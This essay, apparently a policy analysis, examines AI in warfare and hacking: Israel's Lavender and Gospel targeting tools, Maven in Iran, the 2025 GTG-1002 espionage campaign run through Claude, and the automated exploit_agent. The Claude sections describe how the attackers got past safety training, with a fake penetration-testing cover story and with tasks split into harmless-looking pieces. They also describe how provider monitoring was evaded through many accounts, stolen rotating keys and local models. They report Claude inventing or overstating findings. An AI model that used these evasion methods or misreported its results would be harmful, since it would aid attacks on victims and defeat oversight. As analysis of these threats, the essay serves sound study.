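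The number of fighters in Gaza is another reason to doubt that 90% held at the peak. If it did, the list contained 33,300 real militants. Before the war, Israel and the United States estimated that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Lavender also looked for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported in August 2025 that an Israeli intelligence database later listed 47,653 fighters from both groups. Even on that count, Lavender would have had to find 70% of all the fighters in Gaza, which is possible but would have been difficult given that, according to B., Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones before the war.

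The number of identifications counted as correct also depends on how a militant is defined. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample counted such people as linked to Hamas, they would have recorded some civilians as correct identifications.

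### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF denies most of this. In its fullest response, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is "completely false" that the systems use AI to select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike targets in violation of international law.

The IDF says the Gospel and Lavender help analysts cross-reference intelligence that people have already gathered and assessed. In its description, the Gospel suggests objects for closer study, and Lavender is a database that organises information about members of armed groups. The IDF says Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" and that neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target. It adds that the tools make analysts better informed and reduce the risk of error.

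People decide at three points. A trained analyst must independently examine the evidence and identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules require officers to weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians separately for each attack, not once for a whole category of targets.

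In its earlier reply to The Guardian, the IDF went further and said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It defended unguided bombs as standard weapons that aircraft can release precisely, and said a clear majority of its munitions were guided. It blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians, which +972 Magazine's sources partly confirmed.

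Much of this is compatible with the officers' accounts, because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Elliott reconciles the two in the same way, saying that the army designed the tools to assist analysts but that officers used them to validate targets in the first weeks of the war. The IDF told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied only on Lavender, but this may have been true only in some units.

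The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is much harder to believe. In the 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool that used machine learning to find "new terrorists" by ranking people on their similarity to known ones. The military had also made bolder claims about the Gospel. In a statement quoted by Northeast Herald, it said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and in November 2023 it announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

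Some of the criticism is also open to challenge. Elliott calculated that the air force struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. That would leave each lawyer 17 minutes per target, which Elliott thought too little for diligent review. Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied that an army fighting a large war cannot have a lawyer check every file, and that a missing legal review does not prove that commanders ignored the law. Cox is right about that, but his point about lawyers does not excuse an officer who has checked only whether the target is male.

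### Whether the software or the strike rules killed more people

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, a few hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. It also let them attack the lowest-ranking fighters, who had never been a priority. In earlier wars, officers had often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. Kingsley revealed the order. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the attack but said they remained lawful.

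The order came about two weeks before the army approved Lavender's lists for general use. During those two weeks the air force bombed extremely fast, largely from a bank of targets that officers had vetted before the war. The Gospel may have proposed some of those targets, but with that list ready, the army evidently didn't need new software to drop thousands of bombs.

Israel's two strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, come close to a natural experiment. In 2014 the air force bombed his home after phoning the neighbours twice and dropping a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it bombed the house where he was visiting relatives, without warning, and killed him and 20 members of his family. The rules on warnings and civilian deaths had changed between the two strikes. Israel did not need Lavender to identify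 al-Najjar, because it had known who he was for at least nine years.

B.'s testimony also supports this. He said attacks became very difficult when the army lowered the limit from 15 civilians to five, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. Lavender kept producing names, but officers could act on fewer of them.

The database reported in August 2025 helps distinguish the deaths of people misidentified as targets from civilian deaths that were permitted in strikes. It listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when the health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. If that count includes all 8,900, about 83% of the dead were civilians. The share could be lower, because the database omits unidentified fighters and people who fought without belonging to either group it covers. It could also be higher, because many bodies may still be under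 the rubble. The IDF did not dispute the figures at first, but called them incorrect three weeks later.

Let *w* be the share of strikes aimed at a civilian by mistake and *c* the average number of bystanders killed in each strike. If every strike also kills the person it is aimed at, the share of civilians among the dead is

$$\frac{w + c}{1 + c}.$$

If 10% of the names on a target list were wrong and strikes killed no bystanders, 10% of the dead would be civilians. If every name were right but five bystanders died with each target, the share would be 83%, and adding 10% wrong names would raise it only to 85%. Correcting the list would have spared the people on it by mistake, but hardly any of the bystanders. This simple model leaves out ground fighting and strikes on buildings, which killed many of the people in the total. Even so, bystanders, whom the strike rules allowed officers to kill,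 can easily outnumber misidentified targets among the dead.

The software still mattered, because fewer people die under a permissive rule when there are fewer targets. Eleven officers and officials told The New York Times that the air force used up much of its target bank within days. The Washington Post's sources said the Gospel then refilled it quickly enough for the campaign to continue without a pause.

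The two causes, more targets and looser rules, multiply each other's effect. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes, each of which kills one civilian. If software finds ten times as many targets, 1,000 civilians die. If looser rules instead lead to ten deaths per strike, 1,000 also die. With both, 10,000 die, and 9,000 of those deaths would not have happened if either cause had been missing. *'A mass assassination factory'* (Abraham, 2023), an early investigation of the Gospel, blamed permissive strikes and AI together.

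The software may also have influenced the rules by producing so many names that officers had less reason to care about any one of them. One source told +972 Magazine that if an attack was called off, the officers moved on, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. But the army's decision to hunt every junior fighter had created the need for such a long list.

The strike rules probably account for more of the civilian deaths than the software does. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar argument in The National (2024), saying that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. Later events weakly support this, since they suggest that a very high civilian share of deaths does not depend on target lists like those of 2023. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's sources said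 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly under American pressure. Yet about 15 of every 16 people the Israeli military killed in Gaza between March and September 2025 were civilians, according to data from the conflict monitor ACLED in The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025).

A later Israeli manhunt also suggests that the rules for choosing targets matter more than the technology. A task force called NILI uses facial recognition and phone locations to find people who took part in the attack of 7 October. It marks a person for death after finding two pieces of evidence that he took part, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Yeshiva World's *Netzach Yisrael Lo Yeshaker*. The list has thousands of names, and Atlanta Jewish Times' *Israel Targets Oct. 7 Terrorists* puts the number killed so far in the hundreds. The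 technology resembles what Israel used in 2023, but requiring two pieces of evidence about a specific act is much stricter than requiring a high score and a male voice. The targets are still killed without trial, and one of the dead had driven a tractor through the border fence.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The United States has used software for similar work on a larger scale. The Pentagon began Project Maven nearly a decade ago to bring AI into military work. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls that ten times what was possible before Maven.

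American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Rudaw reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said one person had done in two weeks what took 50 to 100 analysts six months in the Iraq war of 2003. That would mean the work per target fell by a factor of at least 600, though Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim because Palantir sells the software.

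Maven is also less narrow than Lavender. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Hvylya, the version used in Iran included Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude, and Maven and Claude together suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Maven is therefore poor evidence about what narrow software does by itself.

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It killed more than 100 children, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and officers had produced the coordinates from outdated data, according to preliminary findings reported by The New York Times (2026).

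The evidence so far points more towards the people who used the data than towards AI, which critics quickly blamed. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of speed. If they are right, the officials disregarded a warning from the software, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Pentagon had not released its findings five months after the strike, so Maven's part in the mistake remains unclear.

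Military operations moved quickly in both Minab and Gaza. Human approval takes time, and an army that buys software to save time will be tempted to shorten the approval process too. Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, insisted that humans had approved the Minab strike. Humans do appear to have approved it, but their approval did not protect the children at the school.

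### Harm from software that cannot act

Lavender and the Gospel only proposed targets. But people could widen the range of targets without changing the software's function, by lowering a threshold or counting civil defence workers as militants. A system that labels people can therefore keep a narrow function while labelling a large share of a population.

The control limit held too, at least formally. Nobody has reported that the software resisted an instruction or carried on after officers told it to stop. According to one of +972 Magazine's sources, the army gave up the mass bombing of junior militants' homes after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon. People could have stopped the harm at almost any moment, and for some weeks they chose not to. (The hackers who ran an espionage campaign through Claude in 2025 also kept a few approval points.)

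On harm, the case counts heavily against the narrowness hypothesis. The software's narrow scope did not keep deaths down, and the number of deaths depended on the limit for each strike, the size and supply of bombs, and how many people were at home. The army tightened its rules in November 2023 and again in January 2024, and the number of munitions it used fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month between February and May. The tighter rules explain only part of that fall, since the army also had fewer bombs and targets left, and none of these changes narrowed the software's scope.

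The technology has spread more through parallel invention than through leaks. Unit 8200 considered hiring Palantir but decided to build its own tools, and the United States developed Maven separately. Most armies would find Lavender hard to copy because it depends on surveillance of nearly the whole population. Israel controls Gaza's telephone networks and has collected data there for decades. A government that watches its own citizens that closely would already have the data needed for a similar system.

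Supporters of lighter rules can best reply that none of this concerns autonomy. They would be right, so Gaza is a poor test of whether narrow autonomous systems stay contained. It is a better test of Aguirre's safe harbors for narrow and passive systems, since Lavender seems to be both. Under his definitions, Lavender would probably belong in RT-0, which has no requirements before deployment, unless it identifies militants as well as a human expert does. Lavender would not have stood out on the three properties that determine the tiers, but it might have under his separate demands on AI in weapons.

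## The Chinese espionage campaign run through Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. People chose the targets and Claude carried out most of each attack, unlike Lavender, which had proposed targets for people to attack.

The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work of the attacks, which excludes choosing targets and approving the next stage.

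### From a target's name to stolen data

The hackers used Claude Code, a tool for programmers in which Claude can run commands as well as write code. Around it they built a framework, a program that split each attack into small jobs, passed these to separate copies of Claude, collected the results and moved the attack to its next phase. The framework also connected Claude to ordinary security tools, most of them open-source, such as network scanners and password crackers. An attack went roughly like this:

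1. A person entered the name of a target.
2. Claude explored the target's network and looked for weak points, often for several targets at once.
3. It worked out a way in, tested it and reported to the operator.
4. Once a person had approved the break-in, Claude entered the network, collected passwords and other credentials, and tried them on further systems.
5. It searched databases and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service.
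6. A person reviewed the findings and approved the final choice of data to steal.

Claude also kept written records throughout, so that another operator could take over. Anthropic found signs that the group gave other teams its access to some networks.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The hackers got around the training by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences, a legitimate job that involves many of the same steps. They also split the attack into tasks small enough to look harmless, and the copy of Claude given each task did not see the rest of the attack.

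### The approval points and the human share of the time

People made the decisions at four points:

- which organisation to attack
- whether to go from exploring a network to breaking in
- whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, at least into sensitive systems
- which data to take and keep

In a shorter summary, Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign.

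Anthropic gives timings for one break-in. Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The human share of the total time is smallest if the shortest review went with the longest machine run, and largest in the opposite case:

$$\frac{2}{240+2} \approx 1\%, \qquad \frac{10}{60+10} \approx 14\%.$$

Longer runs probably produced more to review. If the shortest run had the shortest review and the longest run had the longest, the share was 3 to 4%. In a second example, the theft of a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes, which gives nearly the same range.

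These shares leave out the time spent building the framework. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said that people did it. The shares also measure time rather than importance, and the decision to break in fell within those few minutes. Anthropic puts all the human work on the campaign at 10 to 20% of the effort. At 10%, one person could do the work of ten, which fits Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. At 20%, one person could do the work of only five.

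Klein said that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told the U.S. House in December 2025 that the hackers also stopped for lunch and Chinese national holidays. Anthropic treats this schedule as evidence that the hackers were Chinese. It is also evidence that the campaign depended on people, because a fully autonomous system would have had no reason to stop at those times. Claude could work alone for a few hours, but the campaign seems to have followed office hours because it repeatedly needed a person's approval.

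Even two minutes is six times as long as the 20 seconds that B., the Israeli officer, said he spent on each name from Lavender. The hackers had a practical reason to be more careful, since a false finding would waste their time. But their reviews did nothing to protect the victims, because the operator had already decided to break in and was checking whether it would work.

### The extortion case of August 2025

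Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published three months before the espionage report, described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The thefts may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more. Claude helped break into the networks, examined the stolen financial records to suggest how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes.

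In November, Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as a large step beyond this case, in which it said humans had been "very much in the loop directing operations". That is hard to reconcile with its August account that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to steal. A company that reports a series of such cases may be inclined to stress what is new in each.

The two campaigns probably differed in how Claude received its next instruction. The extortionist gave Claude a file of standing instructions and a cover story, then worked alongside it during the break-ins. GTG-1002's framework issued most instructions automatically, so people spent less time on each target. But Claude did not have more freedom in every respect, because a person approved the final choice of data in the espionage campaign, whereas the extortionist seems to have left much of that choice to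 Claude.

More automation also did not bring more known victims. The extortionist may have hit 17 organisations, while GTG-1002, the more automated campaign, got into only a handful of the 30 or so it attacked. The comparison is rough because the extortionist scanned thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerable ones, while GTG-1002 picked its targets in advance. GTG-1002's targets also included large technology companies, which are usually harder to break into than the religious institutions among the extortionist's targets.

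### Errors and the need to check

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed to have found, which slowed them down. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Errors do more harm when each stage of an attack builds on the last. If an attack has four stages, Claude's report on each is correct 80% of the time, and nobody checks the reports, all four will be right in only 41% of attacks (0.8⁴). An operator who reviews each stage can catch a false report and have Claude try again. At 97% accuracy, 89% of attacks would have no errors, and a hurried attacker might stop reviewing.

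The errors and the approval points were thus partly the same limit. The hackers kept the approval points at least in part because they could not trust the results, and a more reliable model would weaken that reason. (In 2026 some attackers did without approval points altogether, as the next section describes.)

Graham also told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. Defenders already knew how to detect and block the old ones, which may help explain why most of the attempted break-ins failed.

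### Provider monitoring and its blind spots

Anthropic could also watch what the hackers were doing, because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. Its automated systems look for suspicious activity using classifiers trained to recognise hacking and rules that match known patterns. One of these systems raised an alert, and Anthropic staff began to investigate. They banned the hackers' accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and shared what they learned with the authorities.

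Graham said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Mapping its full extent took another ten days, so some accounts may have stayed active for more than three weeks, a long time given that one break-in takes an afternoon. The hackers had spread the work over many accounts and hidden their location. LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that, according to Graham, Anthropic would have flagged them earlier if it had known they were in China. Anthropic says it eventually detected them because of their sustained activity, which suggests that a smaller or slower campaign might have lasted longer.

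Banning an account stops Claude's work through it, but does not recover stolen data or close the extra accounts that Claude had created inside victims' systems for later use. Other teams may also have already been using the group's access. The organisations that Anthropic warned had to deal with these problems themselves.

Monitoring also depends on attackers using a model that somebody else runs. Graham acknowledged this when he told Congress that Anthropic could stop the hackers because they "had to use our systems". No provider can ban hackers who download a capable model and run it on their own computers.

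Stolen access is another way around the monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to Claude and link its use to the customer's bill. The hacker's requests were mixed in with the real owners' requests. Anthropic could still cancel a key once it learned of the theft, but the hacker's tool rotated among several keys.

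### Critics of Anthropic's report

Many security researchers reacted to the November report with disbelief. A common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had included them in its own report on hackers it believed were using AI. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his followers that Anthropic's report contained nothing they could act on. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist who goes by djnn objected that outsiders could verify very little of the report. Anthropic did not answer requests for technical information, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated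 cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. That is a reasonable way to warn potential victims, but it means the public cannot check the account.

Other critics doubted that Claude worked so independently. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. The question misreads the 90%, which is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. A model can do nearly all the work and still fail most of the time, as Claude did here.

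Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, made the better objection that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often people had stepped in, how reliable Claude's output had been, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well. Anthropic bases its figure of 80 to 90% on the timing, volume and pattern of requests, but has not shown how it calculated the percentage from these. It also corrected its summary the day after publication. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, when the true figure was thousands in total, often several per second. That rate is still too fast for a person typing, but ordinary for a computer program.

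Ars Technica asked what the automation was good for if so few of the attacks succeeded. The answer depends on how many more attacks it lets each operator make. If an operator working by hand attacks three organisations in a month and gets into half of them, that makes an average of 1.5 break-ins. If automation lets the same person attack 30 and get into one in six, that makes five. These figures are made up, apart from the 30, and nobody has published what GTG-1002 would have achieved by hand. But they show why a low success rate does not make the method useless, just as it did not make cheap drones useless. Ars Technica also reports that many researchers compared Claude with older hacking tools such as Metasploit, which automated parts of the job without making attacks much more severe.

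Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that regulators would ban open-source models. Anthropic has a political interest in the case, and Graham used his testimony to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But a company is unlikely to invent a story in which spies fooled its main product.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something in private. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed, to send Washington a message. Graham's simpler explanation is that the hackers probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at long tasks. They also went to great lengths to hide, which makes it less likely that they wanted attention.

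### Later evidence on the campaign

Anthropic's summary described an attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein, a member of Anthropic's staff, soon described the campaign more modestly, telling CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) has the most accurate short description, "AI-assisted, partially autonomous".

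In June 2026, Guru, Moix and Klein published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They report that GTG-1002 had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which makes the "handful" of intrusions reported in November sound more serious. The group used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, compared with 16 for the median account. Several accounts that the study rated as low-risk used more than 30, yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute this score to the framework that let Claude carry out one stage after another.

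This partly confirms the critics' point that the individual techniques were ordinary. It also shows that the point is not decisive, because the hackers' advantage came from having a machine string those techniques together. The score is weak evidence, since Anthropic designed the scale and included the model's contribution as one component.

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same method had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anyone can now download programs that do much of what GTG-1002's framework did. The spread limit therefore held for less than a year. The method needs a capable model, but not Claude in particular.

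The later cases make the first one easier to believe, although nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Outside Anthropic, researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework in 2025 with a public version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. Their work shows that such a campaign was feasible but doesn't confirm Anthropic's account of this one. It is very likely that the campaign happened and that Claude did most of the hands-on work, but the 80 to 90% figure is best read as a rough estimate. The link to the Chinese government is less certain. Anthropic had "high confidence" in it in 2025 but wrote of a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in September 2026.

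### Whether a general model with one job is narrow

A defender of lighter rules for narrow systems could say that the campaign doesn't concern those systems, because Claude is a general-purpose model and the attack relied on its generality. Claude wrote programs, found its way around unfamiliar networks, judged which documents would interest an intelligence service, and wrote reports. According to Anthropic's summary, every phase of the attack required the model's general intelligence, its ability to act as an agent, and its access to tools. The narrow systems involved were network scanners and password crackers, which had existed for years and needed a skilled person to operate them. On this view the campaign supports Aguirre, because the danger appeared when somebody added generality and autonomy to narrow tools.

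Companies increasingly build narrow autonomous systems out of general models. A developer who wants an agent to book flights or check software for security holes can give a general model instructions and the necessary tools, which is easier than training a model for the job. GTG-1002 did much the same. Its framework assigned scanning, credential testing and data extraction to separate copies of Claude. The freelancers in Russia planned something similar with the small language model in their drone swarm. If the law treats such products as narrow, their record should count as evidence on whether narrow autonomy stays contained.

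If the whole system is what counts, as *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes, the important question is what keeps that system to its job. The tracking software on a Ukrainian drone has no other abilities, so no instruction could make it read a database. A general model keeps to one job only because of its training, its instructions and the tools it can reach, so anyone who can change the instructions and tools may be able to give it a different job. The hackers used a programming assistant to break into networks and steal data, and they did not have to alter the model to do it.

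The word "fixed" in Aguirre's definition of a narrow system is enough to decide most cases. An agent can reasonably be called narrow if it answers customers' questions about their orders, can see only the order database, and gives its users no way to add tools. Claude Code was not narrow as GTG-1002 used it, because the hackers wrote the instructions and chose the tools. The campaign is therefore poor evidence about how much harm a narrow system can do.

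The campaign is evidence on whether narrow systems have a good record because they are narrow or because of other limits. The known damage was fairly limited, though Anthropic has not published what the hackers stole. Narrow scope cannot have limited it, since Claude's scope is very broad. Errors, human checks, the targets' defences and Anthropic's monitoring were apparently enough for a few weeks. This makes it more plausible that similar limits, and not narrowness, also account for much of the good behaviour of narrow systems. But the campaign is also slight evidence that narrowness helps keep a system to its intended tasks, because strangers could give Claude a job its developer had forbidden, which would be much harder to do with a drone's tracking software.

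The way the hackers divided the work is a problem for any law that assesses systems one at a time. Claude's safeguards let each copy of Claude do its small job because the job looked legitimate. An agency that received separate safety cases for a credential checker and a database summariser might well approve both as narrow, because the danger would appear only when somebody connected them.

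## Cyberattacks of 2026 with no human at any stage

The hackers who ran Claude in 2025 (GTG-1002) had a person approve each break-in. A year later, Google found a system it calls exploit_agent, which doesn't have that step. Google's threat intelligence group described it on 16 November 2026 in its quarterly report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The system connects several AI agents to large language models and breaks into websites through flaws that the makers of the websites' software have already fixed.

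### From a software fix to a break-in

When a company fixes a security flaw, it publishes a patch, and anyone who compares the new code with the old can work out what was wrong. Hackers have long done this by hand, but it takes skill and time, and many sites install the patch before anybody finishes. exploit_agent automates the work, as described by Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, and by Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*:

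1. The system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement.
2. From the differences, the models infer which flaw the patch fixed.
3. They draft an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in.
4. The system runs the exploit against sites that have not installed the patch.

The time this takes matters because the number of unpatched sites shrinks every day. Suppose that half of the remaining sites install a patch every *h* days. The share still open to attack after *t* days is then

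$$2^{-t/h}.$$

If *h* is seven days, a hacker who takes two weeks to write an exploit finds 25% of the sites still open, while one who takes a day finds 91%, or 3.6 times as many victims. The value of *h* is made up, but writing an exploit in one day is realistic. According to Riley, in August 2026 security researchers used language models to write working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, within a day of the flaws becoming public.

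Google also expects attackers to favour patched flaws because a patch limits their search to the code it changed, whereas finding an unknown flaw means searching the whole program.

### How much the system did alone

Google found exploit_agent on a server that the hackers had left open to the internet. Once the system identified a flaw, it could attack without asking for approval, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). A comment in the configuration file described the keys for the language models as "for auto-exploitation". Google could therefore examine files showing that the system was designed to attack without approval, which is firmer evidence than the pattern of requests behind Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work in 2025.

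It is less clear what the system achieved. The server held data stolen from victims, but that data could have come from password-guessing scripts that were also on the server. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that this was the first example Google had identified of hackers automating the whole sequence "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Her words suggest the system got in somewhere, but she may have been describing only the hackers' aim. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously called it an "attempted break-in". The comment in the configuration file also describes the project as a "pilot", so Google may have found a trial.

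*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that there was no human "at any stage of the intrusion". The sentence it quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting the flaw, and an intrusion usually continues after that. The server also had scripts for exploring a victim's network and for installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder return and run commands, and one script for removing webshells planted by rival hackers. It is not known whether agents or people ran these scripts.

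People also set the system up, gave it access and presumably planned to use the data. Their role resembles that of the Russian crew who sent a drone to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and left the rest to its software. The people who set up the cyber system no longer decided whether to break in to a particular place, a decision GTG-1002's operators spent a few minutes on.

Google had already been looking for such a system. In April, Google vice president Sandra Joyce said that nobody had yet widely observed mass attacks run entirely by agents (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In September, the company still had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. Hackers either took this step during the autumn or had taken it earlier without exposing the system by leaving a server open.

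### Russian comments and French websites

Google did not name a group or a state. It thinks the hackers may speak Russian because the comments in the code are in Russian. Riley quotes one that tells whoever sets up the system to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat", which reads like a note from an AI coding assistant to its user. If so, the comment shows which language the user was chatting in, but little about who designed the system. Russian is also widely spoken outside Russia, and comments are easy to fake. "Russian-speaking" is a reasonable guess, but it is not evidence of whether the Russian government was involved.

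Data on the server suggested that the hackers were most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations they had broken into. The known damage is therefore an unspecified amount of stolen data.

Google also announced the finding in a second post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which promotes its own product, Google AI Threat Defense. This commercial interest is no reason to think Google made up the server, but it is a reason to be wary of the word "era" when the evidence for full automation is one installation.

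### Models that no provider can ban

exploit_agent used several models, some of them hosted by AI companies and some running locally, on hardware the hackers controlled. A company that noticed the abuse could cancel the keys to its hosted model, much as Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts. It could do nothing about the local models, because nobody but the hackers sees what they ask such a model, and there is no account to close.

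In the May edition of its tracker, Google analysed an earlier case, PROMPTSPY, malicious software for Android phones that sent a description of the screen to Google's model Gemini and followed the answer about where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. The makers had prepared for this by building in a way to replace the Gemini keys remotely, but they would still have needed new keys each time, unlike with a capable enough local model.

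Hackers can also run models on someone else's hardware. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics processors. According to Matthews, such intruders have run up more than $100,000 in charges for some victims in a single day. A bill that large tends to get noticed, and the cloud company can then cut off the intruder, whereas a hacker who buys a graphics card pays once and raises no alarm.

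Local models are usually weaker than the best hosted ones, but turning a patch into an exploit is a narrow task, and developers can train a small model for it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Cisco, tested 17 language models on drafting exploits from descriptions of known flaws. They also trained a compact open-weight model, which anyone can download, for the same task. Its 8 billion parameters take up about 4 GB when compressed to half a byte each, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. Forescout, a security company, found that users of underground forums were more interested in commercial and open-source models than in models made for criminals.

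Removing a model from the developer's website also doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Safety training helps only until someone removes it or bypasses it with prompts, and people running the model on their own computers can try as often as they like.

### The year's other attacks by agents

In most of the other cases, people did more. The best known is a theft of passwords and access keys from the second quarter of 2026, which Google described in September. The thief first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. According to ITPro, the thief then used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft in less than six hours. It compromised thousands of third-party credentials. CyberInsider reports that, without continuous human input, the agents ran the scans, fixed errors and changed internet addresses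 to avoid being blocked. The techniques were old, and SecurityBrief Asia reports that the research described an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to full autonomy.

Four days after the PaperCut flaws became public, the security company GreyNoise tracked a larger attack that exploited them. The attackers hit hundreds of organisations and probably used language models to build their exploits. At one organisation, they gained control of the whole network within minutes. It is unclear how often a person intervened.

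Switzerland confirmed its first cases in November. Attackers using AI agents targeted five organisations and broke into four, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five operated critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and drinking water suppliers, and the attackers broke into two of those three. The attacks caused no major disruptions. The Swiss cybersecurity agency did not name the victims, and nobody knows who the attackers were.

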